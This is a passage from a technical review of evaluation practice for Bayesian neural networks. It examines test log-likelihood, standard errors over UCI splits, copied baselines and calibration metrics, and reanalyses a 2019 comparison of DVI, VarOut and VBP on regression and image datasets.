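$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi v)-\frac{(y-m)^2}{2v}.$$

*Kalman Bayesian Neural Networks for Closed-form Online Learning* (2021) uses this formula with the sign reversed. The first term favours small variances, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with the variance. For an error of 1, different predicted variances give these scores:

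| Predicted variance | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.38 | −50.00 | −48.62 |
| 0.25 | −0.23 | −2.00 | −2.23 |
| 1 | −0.92 | −0.50 | −1.42 |
| 4 | −1.61 | −0.13 | −1.74 |
| 100 | −3.22 | −0.01 | −3.23 |

The score is highest when the variance equals the squared error. A variance four times too small lowers the score by 0.81, while one four times too large lowers it by 0.32. This difference grows quickly as the variance gets further from the squared error, so a few overconfident errors can dominate the average. The Boston housing test sets have about 51 points, so if one point scored −48.62 instead of −1.42, the average would fall by 0.93.

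If a model predicts the same variance everywhere, replacing (y − m)² in the formula with the mean squared error gives the average score. The best constant variance is therefore the squared RMSE, which gives a score of −1.42 − log(RMSE). Comparing a model's log-likelihood with this score shows how much the log-likelihood adds to the RMSE. The table makes this comparison for PBP, using the results of Hernández-Lobato and Adams.

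| Dataset | PBP's RMSE | −1.42 − log(RMSE) | PBP's log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 4.732 | −2.97 | −2.97 |
| Power plant | 4.124 | −2.84 | −2.84 |
| Kin8nm | 0.098 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Boston | 3.014 | −2.52 | −2.57 |
| Yacht | 1.015 | −1.43 | −1.63 |

On most datasets, PBP's log-likelihood is almost exactly the best score a constant variance could give at the same RMSE. The scores therefore contain little evidence that its uncertainty was larger for the inputs where its errors were larger. A model can beat the constant-variance score only by predicting such differences. Suppose the noise variance is 0.1 for half of the inputs and 1.9 for the other half. A constant variance of 1 scores −1.42 on average, while the correct variances score −1.00 with the same RMSE. Letting a network predict its own noise can therefore raise the score substantially.

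### Why the naval scores are near +6

A density is a probability per unit of the target, so it can exceed 1 and its log can be positive. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.001 has a peak density of about 399, and the log of that is 5.99. DVI scored 6.29 on the naval data, where the targets vary so little that PBP's RMSE is 0.006. On the protein data, where typical errors are above 4, scores are close to −3. This difference doesn't mean that any method predicts naval engines better than proteins.

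The log-likelihood also depends on the units of the targets. Converting targets and predictions from centimetres to millimetres makes every value ten times as large and every density a tenth as large, so the score falls by log 10, or 2.30, although the predictions are equally good. Hernández-Lobato and Adams rescale each target to unit variance for training but return to the original units before scoring, so the published scores depend on each dataset's units. A change of units shifts the scores of two methods on the same dataset equally, so the difference between them stays the same.

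A related problem arises when the targets are whole numbers, like the grades in the wine data. A model can then raise its log-likelihood without limit by putting very narrow spikes of density at the whole numbers. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) cites two papers from 2005 that pointed this out.

### One network, several scores

The predictive density of a Bayesian network is an average over its weights. A sampling method estimates it with S draws from q and takes the log:

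$$\log\Big(\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,w_s)\Big).$$

The average inside the brackets is an unbiased estimate of the density, but its log is too low on average. The log is concave, so an underestimate of the density lowers the log by more than an equal overestimate raises it. *PACOH* (2020) gives this argument for a similar estimator and notes that the bias vanishes as the number of draws grows.

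Suppose half of the plausible networks give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the correct log-likelihood is −0.69. The expected estimate is −1.20 with one draw, −0.95 with two and −0.73 with ten. In regression with Gaussian outputs and correct predictive distributions, the bias is roughly the ratio of model variance to noise variance, divided by 2S, where S is the number of draws. If the two variances are equal, using ten draws lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.05, which is as large as most of the gaps between DVI and sampling reported in 2019. If the model variance is a tenth of the noise variance, the drop is about 0.005. According to *Laplace Redux* (2021), 10 or 20 draws are standard.

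DVI and VBP avoid this bias in regression because they score a single Gaussian with the computed mean and variance, but that Gaussian can differ from the true mixture. In the earlier case, where half of the networks predict −1 and half predict +1, a target at y = 1 scores 0.69 under the mixture and −1.42 under the single Gaussian if the noise standard deviation is 0.1. A target at y = 0 scores −48.6 under the mixture and −0.92 under the Gaussian. Using a single Gaussian can therefore raise or lower a method's score, depending on where the targets fall. When Wu and colleagues sampled the outputs instead, their scores changed little on most datasets.

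Both scores also differ from the expected log-likelihood in the ELBO, which averages the logs instead of taking the log of the average. Suppose a network has a noise variance of 0.25, a model variance of 0.25 and an error of 1. The predictive variance is 0.5, so the test log-likelihood is −1.57, while the expected log-likelihood is −2.73. With no model variance, both would be −2.23. The model variance therefore raises the test log-likelihood by 0.65 and lowers the expected log-likelihood by 0.50. Because adding model variance always lowers the expected log-likelihood, that measure cannot show whether a method's epistemic uncertainty is useful.

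Papers do not always distinguish the average of the logs from the log of the average. *Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo* (2026) reports the average of the logs over 500 draws and calls it the test NLL. *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) compares both as training objectives for a mixture of networks. Training on the average of the logs gave better test results on CIFAR-10, but the paper always uses the log of the average for evaluation.

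### The UCI protocol

Most published comparisons of DVI, VBP and their relatives in regression follow the design of Hernández-Lobato and Adams. They chose ten public datasets, ranging from 308 yacht measurements to 515,345 songs. As in the DVI experiments, they used a small network with one hidden layer and 20 random splits into 90 per cent training and 10 per cent test data. The protein dataset had only five splits and the song dataset only one. For each split, they trained for 40 passes over the training data and calculated the RMSE and test log-likelihood. They reported the average over the splits with its standard error. If a method had settings to tune, they tuned them on a fifth of the training data.

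The protocol can run on an ordinary computer, which helps explain why it has lasted. *BALI* (2024), a Bayesian method that fits a network one layer at a time, still used the 20 splits and the same small network. Most of its competitors' scores came from earlier papers. Haußmann and colleagues likewise copied their regression scores for DVI and PBP from the original papers and ran only VarOut and VBP themselves.

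### What the standard errors show

Small test sets give noisy scores. For a perfectly calibrated Gaussian prediction, the log density varies from point to point with a standard deviation of 0.71, so its average has a standard error of 0.10 over 51 Boston test points and 0.13 over 31 yacht points. In practice the scores vary more. Hernández-Lobato and Adams report a standard error of 0.089 for PBP on Boston after 20 splits, which implies a standard deviation of 0.40 between splits. Much of this variation probably comes from which of a few badly predicted houses land in the test set.

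The published standard error is the standard deviation of the 20 scores divided by √20, which is correct for independent scores. These scores are not independent, because any two training sets share about 90 per cent of their points and each point appears in two test sets on average. The standard error therefore describes how precisely 20 splits estimate the average over all possible splits of this one dataset. It understates how much the result would change with a new dataset from the same source.

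Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a correction in 2003. If s is the standard deviation over K splits, the corrected standard error is

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac1K+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}} .$$

With 20 splits and a test-to-training ratio of 1/9, the corrected standard error is 1.8 times the usual one, so PBP's 0.089 on Boston becomes 0.16. Adding splits soon stops helping, since the corrected error never falls below s/3, where s is the standard deviation across splits.

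*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through an example with 50 splits, in which one algorithm beats another by 0.025 on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.040. The corrected test gives a p-value of 0.091, whereas the uncorrected test gives 0.000055, which would look conclusive.

*Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) acknowledges that the correction is a rule of thumb, but its benchmark omits the uncorrected version because earlier work had found it clearly worse. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) shows that, for one family of tests, the uncorrected variance is too small whenever results from different folds are positively correlated, and the corrected variance can be too large.

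Comparing two methods split by split, as in that example, removes the variation caused by some test sets being harder than others. This requires running both methods on the same splits, which is impossible when one method's scores are copied from another paper.

### Strong baselines

A standard error also does not show whether someone trained a competing method badly. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that this had happened repeatedly. The original protocol stops training after 40 passes because it also compares training times. Some later papers trained their own methods to convergence but compared them with other methods' 40-pass scores. The paper on VMG, a form of variational inference with correlated weights, used such scores for Monte Carlo dropout, and a paper on a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo used them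 for PBP and Graves's sampling method. Two more papers compared their methods only with VMG.

Mukhoti and colleagues retrained Monte Carlo dropout for 4,000 passes over the training data. In a second experiment, they also chose the dropout rate and noise precision by grid search on validation data. The table shows the resulting test log-likelihoods on six of the nine datasets. It also includes VMG and PBP-MV, an extension of PBP that, like VMG, allows correlated weights.

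| Dataset | Dropout, 40 passes | Dropout, 4,000 passes | Dropout, 4,000 passes, tuned | VMG | PBP-MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.46 | −2.40 | −2.40 | −2.46 | −2.54 |
| Concrete | −3.04 | −2.97 | −2.93 | −3.01 | −3.04 |
| Energy | −1.99 | −1.72 | −1.21 | −1.06 | −1.01 |
| Kin8nm | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Naval | 3.80 | 3.91 | 4.45 | 2.46 | 4.85 |
| Yacht | −1.55 | −1.38 | −1.25 | −1.30 | −1.64 |

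On the energy data, longer training and tuning raised dropout's score by 0.78 and lowered its RMSE from 1.66 to 0.54. The published standard error of the 40-pass score was 0.02. VMG beats the 40-pass version of dropout on five of the nine datasets, loses on three and ties on one. It beats the tuned version on two and loses on seven.

Mukhoti and colleagues write that, where dropout is not the best method, it is second only to PBP-MV. This overstates dropout's log-likelihood results, since VMG also beats it on energy, and a network with a different prior scores 5.52 on naval. They recommend running every method in an identical setup, but their own comparison does not fully do this because they copied the competitors' scores from the original papers.

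The same caution applies to DVI's lead over PBP, because Wu and colleagues report scores at convergence, whereas PBP's published scores come from 40 passes over the data. But longer training might not help PBP as much as it helped dropout, because each extra pass counts the same data again and makes PBP's variances too small.

*ELBOing Stein* (2024) follows parts of this advice. It reuses the splits of Mukhoti and colleagues and tunes the learning rate for each method and dataset on validation data. However, it picks the learning rate with the lowest RMSE, which may not be the best one for log-likelihood. Following Foong and colleagues, it also adds "gap" splits, which hold out a middle range of one input feature at a time.

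Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, argue for replacing the UCI datasets because methods that do well on them often fail in applications. Their benchmark has 35,126 photographs of retinas for training and 53,576 for testing. They tune each method separately and train it from nine random starting points. They also give the mean-field network fewer channels, so that its extra variance parameters don't make it larger than the other networks. A second test set contains photographs from India, taken with different cameras and from a different population.

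### When log-likelihood misleads

Test log-likelihood is useful for comparing models because, with enough test data, the model with the higher score has a predictive distribution closer to the true one in KL divergence. Papers often also use it as evidence that one method approximates the posterior better than another, but Deshpande and colleagues constructed examples in which this inference fails.

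In the first example, 100 points scatter around a sloped line, with more noise on one side than on the other. A Bayesian linear regression assumes a constant noise variance of 1, which is too small everywhere. A mean-field approximation is almost identical to the exact posterior. Deshpande and colleagues then inflated the approximation's variance step by step. It moved steadily further from the exact posterior, but its test log-likelihood rose because the extra model variance made up for the missing noise. Under the exact posterior, the 95 per cent interval for the slope runs from 0.63 to 1.07, so the data clearly show an upward trend. Under the approximation with the highest test log-likelihood, it runs from −0.29 to 1.99, and a user would conclude that there may be no trend.

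The table of scores for an error of 1 shows how large this effect can be. If the typical squared error is 1 and the model fixes the noise variance at 0.25, the score is −2.23. Adding a model variance of 0.75 raises the score to −1.42, however well the data determine the weights.

The second example uses an existing method, SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that an optimiser visits late in training. Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to 500 points from a curve and tried five learning rates. The rate with the highest test log-likelihood gave the worst approximation to the exact posterior. Its interval for the slope ran from −4.46 to 0.74, while the exact posterior's ran from −1.96 to −1.79.

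Correctly specified models can be affected too, as a third example with only ten training points shows. With so little data, the exact posterior is centred some way from the true weights. Widening an approximation put more probability near the true weights and raised its score above that of the exact posterior, but widening it further eventually lowered the score.

Log-likelihood can also favour too little uncertainty. *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (2019) trained networks on data with a gap between −1 and 1 and tested them on evenly spaced points from −4 to 4. PBP scored higher (−0.25) than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (−0.42), although PBP's uncertainty was far smaller than that of the true posterior. PBP's mean happened to fit the test points, so its narrow distribution raised its score.

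Log-likelihood and RMSE can also rank models differently. Deshpande and colleagues generated 100,000 training points around the line y = x, with noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. They compared a model that had the right line but assumed Gaussian noise with one that correctly assumed Laplace noise but whose line had to cross the vertical axis at 0.45 instead of 0. On 395,000 test points, the Gaussian model had the lower RMSE (1.000 against 1.025), but the Laplace model had the higher log-likelihood (−1.389 against −1.420). Both differences were far larger than their standard errors. The Gaussian model is the better choice for point forecasts, though the Laplace model may be preferable for estimating the probability of a large deviation.

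DVI, VBP and variational dropout all approximate a posterior, so these examples apply to them. A higher score for one of them is good evidence that it predicts better on data like the test set, but very weak evidence that its approximation is closer to the true posterior. Deshpande and colleagues suggest testing the approximation directly, for instance on models with an exact solution or against a long run of a reliable sampling method.

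### Calibration and the Brier score

A classifier is *calibrated* if, among all predictions made with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent are correct. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big| .$$

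Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.80. It makes the other 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65. If each group has its own bin, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. If all 100 predictions share one bin, the mean confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.74. The ECE is then only 0.04, because underconfidence in the second group partly cancels overconfidence in the first.

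The ECE directly measures how closely a classifier's stated probabilities match how often it is right, which neither the error rate nor the log-likelihood does. But it doesn't measure how informative those probabilities are. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives every class 10 per cent for every image is perfectly calibrated but useless. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) add, in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, that the ECE is a biased estimate, that the bias can differ between models, and that it covers only the class with the highest probability. A refined version with adaptive bins still ranked methods differently depending on the number of bins.

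The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Like the log-likelihood, it depends on both accuracy and calibration, but it has an upper limit. In a two-class problem, averaging over the classes, a prediction that gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 has a Brier score of 0.980 and a log-likelihood of −4.6. Lowering that probability to 0.0001 changes the Brier score only to 1.000, but the log-likelihood falls to −9.2. The Brier score is therefore less sensitive to a few very bad predictions, which is a disadvantage if those are the ones that matter. Ashukha and colleagues found that the two scores correlate strongly across many image classifiers.

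Ashukha and colleagues also found that log-likelihood comparisons can change after *temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by one number chosen on held-out data. This corrects general over- or underconfidence and leaves an ordinary network's predicted classes unchanged. They recommend comparing methods only after scaling. To avoid setting aside training data, they tune the temperature on half of the test set, score the other half, swap the halves, and average over five random divisions. After scaling, the advantage of several Bayesian methods over ordinary networks mostly disappeared. The scaled log-likelihood had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy, so it too largely reflects how often the classifier is right.

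### Selective prediction

In *selective prediction*, the model answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold and passes the remaining cases to a person. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and *risk* is the error rate among them. *Coverage at a fixed risk* is the largest share of cases the model can answer while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit.

Suppose a classifier makes 12 errors on 100 images, and 4 of them are among the 80 images with the highest confidence. If the permitted risk is 5 per cent, it can answer at least those 80. A second classifier makes the same 12 errors, but they are spread evenly over all confidence levels. Its risk is about 12 per cent at any coverage, so it can meet the limit only by luck. The two classifiers have the same error rate, and could also have the same ECE if the second gave every image a confidence of 0.88.

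This measure depends only on the order of the uncertainties. Multiplying every variance by ten would greatly lower a regression model's log-likelihood but leave its coverage unchanged. For the same reason, Ashukha and colleagues prefer to compare models after rejecting the same number of cases from each, instead of applying the same confidence threshold, which would reject different numbers from models with different temperatures. They also warn against the common practice of comparing models by how well uncertainty separates their correct answers from their errors, because models make different errors and the scores therefore come from different classification tasks.

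Filos and colleagues base their retina benchmark on the idea that a hospital could send the images the model is least certain about to a specialist. They measure accuracy on the remaining images as the share of referrals rises. This accuracy increases if the uncertainty estimates are useful, but stays flat if images are referred at random.

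## Which method scored best in direct comparison?

The 2019 version of the VBP paper compares all three methods. VBP had the lowest error on all four image datasets. On nine regression datasets, the methods scored nearly the same, apart from one large gap. VBP's developers ran the comparison and took some scores for competing methods from other papers, so interpreting the results requires knowing the setup.

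### Nine regression datasets

Haußmann and colleagues followed the usual UCI design of 20 random splits and one hidden layer. They ran VarOut and VBP themselves, with the same fixed prior for every dataset and one noise level for all inputs. They copied the scores of DVI and probabilistic back-propagation (PBP) from the original papers. The table gives average test log-likelihoods with standard errors, and higher is better.

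| Dataset | DVI | PBP | VarOut | VBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.58 ± 0.04 | −2.57 ± 0.09 | −2.59 ± 0.03 | −2.59 ± 0.03 |
| Concrete | −3.23 ± 0.01 | −3.16 ± 0.02 | −3.18 ± 0.02 | −3.15 ± 0.02 |
| Energy | −2.09 ± 0.06 | −2.04 ± 0.02 | −1.25 ± 0.05 | −1.11 ± 0.07 |
| Kin8nm | 1.01 ± 0.01 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.01 | 1.04 ± 0.01 |
| Naval | 5.84 ± 0.06 | 3.73 ± 0.01 | 5.52 ± 0.04 | 5.79 ± 0.07 |
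| Power plant | −2.82 ± 0.00 | −2.84 ± 0.01 | −2.83 ± 0.01 | −2.85 ± 0.01 |
| Protein | −2.94 ± 0.00 | −2.97 ± 0.00 | −2.92 ± 0.00 | −2.92 ± 0.00 |
| Wine | −0.96 ± 0.01 | −0.97 ± 0.01 | −0.96 ± 0.01 | −0.96 ± 0.01 |
| Yacht | −1.41 ± 0.03 | −1.63 ± 0.02 | −1.65 ± 0.05 | −1.54 ± 0.06 |

VBP beats VarOut on five datasets, ties on three and loses on one. Against DVI, it wins on four, loses on four and ties on wine. VBP's nine scores add up to 0.89 more than DVI's, but VBP leads by 0.98 on energy alone, so DVI is slightly ahead on the other eight combined.

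The leads over VarOut are small relative to the noise. If the two sets of scores are independent, the largest lead, 0.27 on naval, has a standard error of 0.08, or 0.14 after the correction for overlapping splits. The leads of 0.14 on energy and 0.11 on yacht are smaller than their corrected standard errors. Comparing the two methods split by split might be more precise, but the paper has only the averages.

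The DVI and VarOut columns show how much scores vary for reasons other than the inference method. With one hidden layer and constant noise, DVI computes the data-fit term exactly and VarOut estimates it without bias, so given the same prior and thorough training, the two should reach about the same solution. But their scores differ by 0.84 on energy, 0.32 on naval and 0.24 on yacht. Leftover gradient noise could explain why VarOut scores worse on naval and yacht, but not why it scores much better on energy. VBP is always within 0.14 of the better of these two methods, so the regression table gives little reason to prefer any of the three.

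### The energy gap

The priors differ because Wu and colleagues set DVI's prior variances by empirical Bayes, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 1 on energy. When they used a hand-tuned prior instead, DVI's energy score changed by only 0.06, although that test used the version of DVI that predicts its own noise.

Poor training is a more likely cause of DVI's low score. By the rule for a constant predictive variance, DVI's −2.09 corresponds to an RMSE of about 1.95, and VBP's −1.11 to about 0.73. This large gap suggests that the DVI network fitted the energy data badly. Mukhoti and colleagues improved Monte Carlo dropout's similar score on this dataset by 0.78 through longer training and tuning.

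It is also unclear how Wu and colleagues set the constant noise level. They describe this version of DVI as having a log noise variance of zero, which would fix the variance at 1. A Gaussian with that variance has a log density of at most −0.92, but DVI scored 5.84 on naval, so they must have rescaled the targets, fitted the noise level in some other way, or both.

### The noise model matters more than the inference method

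Haußmann and colleagues used DVI's constant-noise scores because VarOut and VBP also assume constant noise. This is reasonable for comparing inference methods, but it leaves out DVI's best results. The next table compares VBP with the version of DVI that predicts a noise level for each input. It also includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results from the appendix of the DVI paper.

| Dataset | VBP, constant noise | DVI, variable noise | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
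|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.59 | −2.41 | −2.27 |
| Concrete | −3.15 | −3.06 | −2.72 |
| Energy | −1.11 | −1.01 | −0.93 |
| Kin8nm | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.35 |
| Naval | 5.79 | 6.29 | 7.31 |
| Power plant | −2.85 | −2.80 | −2.70 |
| Protein | −2.92 | −2.85 | −2.77 |
| Wine | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.91 |
| Yacht | −1.54 | −0.47 | −1.62 |

With variable noise, DVI and the plain weight sampling that Wu and colleagues used as their baseline both beat VBP on all nine datasets. Judging by these published scores, letting the network predict its own noise would improve results more than switching from sampling to VBP.

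VBP could in principle use the same likelihood, but it would have to ignore the covariance between the predicted value and the log noise level, which its recursion doesn't produce. The 2019 comparison didn't include this version, so we can't tell from its scores whether VBP with variable noise would match DVI.

### The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scores

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Hernández-Lobato and Adams call the gold standard for Bayesian neural networks, scored higher than VarOut on all nine datasets, and higher than VBP and constant-noise DVI on every dataset except yacht. On naval, it beat the best of those three methods by 1.47, while the three differed from one another by at most 0.32. This again suggests that the mean-field posterior is the larger source of error.

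The comparison is loose, though, because Wu and colleagues took the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo row from a 2016 paper by Thang Bui and colleagues, who used a separate software toolbox. The prior and the noise model may therefore not match, and the Yacht results suggest that they don't. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored −1.62 on Yacht, close to the constant-noise methods and 1.15 below DVI with variable noise. Sampling the same model's posterior more faithfully would be unlikely to lower the score that much, but a constant noise level would explain the gap. If the sampler also used constant noise on energy, its −0.93 is more impressive, since DVI needed variable noise to get near it.

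Some other rows in the same collection look odd. For example, a mean-field network trained with local reparameterisation scored 2.40 on kin8nm, which would require an RMSE of about 0.022 if the predictive variance were constant. None of the eight methods tested on kin8nm in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* got below 0.067, even with two hidden layers. Bui's group may have scaled or scored the data differently. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo score of 1.35 corresponds to an RMSE of about 0.063, which is more believable.

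The collection also includes Gaussian processes and deep Gaussian processes. Across all these methods, DVI scores highest on only one dataset, yacht.

### What happens when papers copy scores

VarOut is a form of mean-field inference trained by sampling, and several groups have published scores for this family on the energy dataset. Bui's group reported −2.38, Haußmann and colleagues −1.25, and Wu and colleagues −1.03 with variable noise. *BALI* lists −1.50, and *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* reports −1.54 for a deeper network with variable noise. These scores span 1.35, more than the 0.98 between the best and worst methods on energy in the VBP paper's table. A score copied from another paper also reflects that paper's noise model, prior and training procedure.

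Scores copied from earlier papers can also be credited to the wrong experiment. Schmitt and Roth (2021), in *Sampling-free Variational Inference for Neural Networks with Multiplicative Activation Noise*, compare their own method with DVI and with sampled mean-field inference. They credit the sampled scores to Wu and colleagues' implementation, but the scores are from Bui's group, and Wu and colleagues had reprinted them in their appendix. In Schmitt and Roth's table, DVI beats sampling by 1.37 on the energy dataset. When Wu and colleagues ran both methods themselves with the same model, the difference was 0.02.

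Haußmann and colleagues weren't unusual in copying DVI's scores. The main results table in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* also compares Farquhar's own two methods with five rows taken from other papers. Farquhar warns there against relying too much on the UCI datasets, because the advantages of neural networks aren't critical on them. But Farquhar also thinks abandoning them completely could be a mistake, since most recent work tests Bayesian networks on images, and regression can expose weaknesses that don't show up in image tests.

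### Four image datasets

For classification, Haußmann and colleagues ran all three methods themselves on a small convolutional network modelled on LeNet-5, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. For the MNIST digits and the clothing photographs of Fashion-MNIST, the convolutions had 20 and 50 channels and the hidden fully connected layer had 500 units. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both convolutions had 192 channels and the hidden fully connected layer had 1,000 units. All three methods used the same prior, initial values, optimiser and learning rate, and each trained for 100 passes over the data.

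The first table gives the error rates in per cent, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Dataset | VarOut | DVI | VBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.12 ± 0.05 | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 0.85 ± 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.81 ± 0.24 | 10.33 ± 0.07 | 10.10 ± 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 33.40 ± 1.06 | 35.15 ± 1.13 | 31.33 ± 1.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.85 ± 1.43 | 66.21 ± 1.14 | 60.97 ± 1.61 |

The test log-likelihoods mostly give the same order:

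| Dataset | VarOut | DVI | VBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −0.03 ± 0.00 | −0.03 ± 0.00 | −0.03 ± 0.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.30 ± 0.00 | −0.29 ± 0.00 | −0.28 ± 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.95 ± 0.03 | −1.00 ± 0.03 | −0.90 ± 0.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | −2.44 ± 0.06 | −2.61 ± 0.06 | −2.37 ± 0.08 |

The classification results are better evidence for VBP than the regression results. VBP leads DVI by 3.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on CIFAR-100, between five and six standard errors each. Its lead over VarOut is about three standard errors on CIFAR-10 but only about two on CIFAR-100, which could still be luck with five runs per method. On MNIST, VBP's lead over DVI is 12 of the 10,000 test images. DVI scores higher than VarOut on the two easier datasets and lower on CIFAR.

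Comparing methods under identical settings is not always fair, because a learning rate or prior that suits one method can worsen another's results. Haußmann and colleagues do not describe tuning the settings for each method separately, nor do they report how many draws VarOut used for its predictions. Too few draws would lower its log-likelihood.

Wu and colleagues published no classification results for DVI, so Haußmann and colleagues had no reference score for checking their DVI classifier. They write that they used the "mean-field setup" of DVI, which in practice must have been close to dDVI, the version that drops the covariances between units. They cannot have used full DVI, because without padding the first convolution on a CIFAR image produces 192 × 14 × 14 = 37,632 values, and their covariance matrix would have about 1.4 billion entries for every image. Their result therefore doesn't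 show how well DVI would classify images if it kept the covariances.

All of these networks performed poorly by CIFAR-10 standards. Molchanov and colleagues had already reached an error of 7.3 per cent with a larger network in 2017. Haußmann and colleagues also did not train an ordinary network of the same size, so we can use their results to rank the three methods but not to judge whether any of them improved on standard training.

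### A single pass over the data

In a third experiment, each method processed every training image only once. Kandemir had used this online setting to show the advantages of V-ReLU-Net, VBP's predecessor. The MNIST network had one hidden layer of 500 units, and the CIFAR-10 network had two, with 2,048 and 1,024 units. The scores are test accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations over ten runs.

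| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| V-ReLU-Net | 92.8 ± 0.2 | 47.1 ± 0.2 |
| VarOut | 96.7 ± 0.2 | 47.8 ± 0.3 |
| DVI | 96.6 ± 0.2 | 48.7 ± 0.4 |
| VBP | 96.6 ± 0.2 | 48.3 ± 0.4 |

V-ReLU-Net scores well below the others on MNIST, so its gradient-free updates did not give it an advantage even in the setting meant to favour them. The other three score almost the same, with DVI slightly ahead on CIFAR-10. Their scores may be close because training had so little time to change the weights' variances. All three start with a standard deviation of about 0.011 per weight, and with so little noise they behave much like the same ordinary network.

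### Why VBP might do better on images

Haußmann and colleagues attribute VBP's results to network width and depth. They write that VBP copes better with the wider networks used for CIFAR, and that its advantage grows from the shallow regression networks to the deeper classifiers. Their experiments do not isolate either factor, because the wider networks were also trained on harder images, and the deeper networks had a different task, likelihood and prior. Testing the explanation would have required varying width or depth on a single dataset.

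Width alone is also unlikely to explain why DVI struggled, because its Gaussian approximation should improve as more terms enter each sum. In the online test, DVI's lead over VBP came in the network with the widest fully connected layers. Schmitt and Roth's results are further evidence against a general weakness in DVI. They trained a mean-field network on CIFAR-10 with nearly the same rules as dDVI, using exact ReLU moments and no covariances. With a better architecture, its error was 7.7 per cent, compared with 8.0 for the ordinary version of that network. On MNIST, their LeNet had an error of 0.57 per cent with these rules, lower than any in the VBP paper.

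Another possible explanation is that VBP predicts with the mean network. Its output mean ignores the weights' variances, so noise in the weights cannot change the predicted class, as it can in DVI and VarOut. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* treats leaving out the variances' effect on the mean as a linearisation error, and it is one when describing the averaged network. But a classifier may do better without that effect if the posterior contains too much noise.

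The prior makes this especially plausible for the CIFAR networks. Haußmann and colleagues gave every weight a prior standard deviation of 0.1, regardless of layer size. They followed the usual initialisation, which makes weights smaller in layers with more inputs. A unit in the second convolution has 500 inputs in the MNIST network and 4,800 in the CIFAR network, so its weights have typical initial sizes of about 0.063 on MNIST and 0.020 on CIFAR. The prior therefore pulls the noise in each of these weights towards about 1.6 times the weight's typical initial size on MNIST, but about 5 times on CIFAR.

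Heavy noise makes DVI's ReLU units almost linear on average. When a unit's mean pre-activation γ rises slightly, its mean output rises by a fraction Φ(γ/√δ) of that amount, where δ is the variance of the pre-activation. With a standard deviation of 3, this fraction is 0.43 at γ = −0.5 and 0.57 at γ = 0.5. A network of linear units can only compute linear functions. In VBP, the fraction still jumps from 0 to 1, so the mean network keeps its full flexibility. Shrinking the variances avoids the problem in DVI but increases the divergence from the prior.

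Nobody tested this account in 2019 either. A simple test could set every weight in the trained DVI and VarOut networks to its mean and classify the test images again. If their errors fell to VBP's level, noise in the predictions would be the likely cause of their higher error. Repeating the experiment with a prior scaled to the size of each layer would show whether the fixed prior was responsible.

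VBP's advantage can't come simply from predicting as an ordinary network does. *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reports CIFAR-10 errors of 34.0 per cent for an ordinary small convolutional network, 30.1 for sampled mean-field inference and 26.9 for Monte Carlo dropout. On photographs of house numbers, the errors were 12.3, 10.6 and 9.2 per cent respectively. The ordinary network had badly overfitted, with a log-likelihood of −2.85 on CIFAR-10, which is worse than giving all ten classes equal probability. VBP's training objective guards against this by penalising both large weights and the variance of the outputs. If the mean network does explain VBP's results, regularisation during training must be part of the reason.

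### Reruns by other groups

Later papers have compared DVI with sampling again, but none of those discussed here includes VBP, so they cannot confirm its lead on images. Schmitt and Roth come closest, adopting VBP's rule for max-pooling but using exact moments for the ReLU.

In regression, DVI's advantage over sampling has held up fairly well. In 2024, Wright and colleagues found that DVI did better on six datasets and worse on two. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* compares DVI with Bayes by Backprop in networks with two hidden layers of 50 units and variable noise. DVI had the higher log-likelihood on all eight datasets, but its predictions were no more accurate overall.

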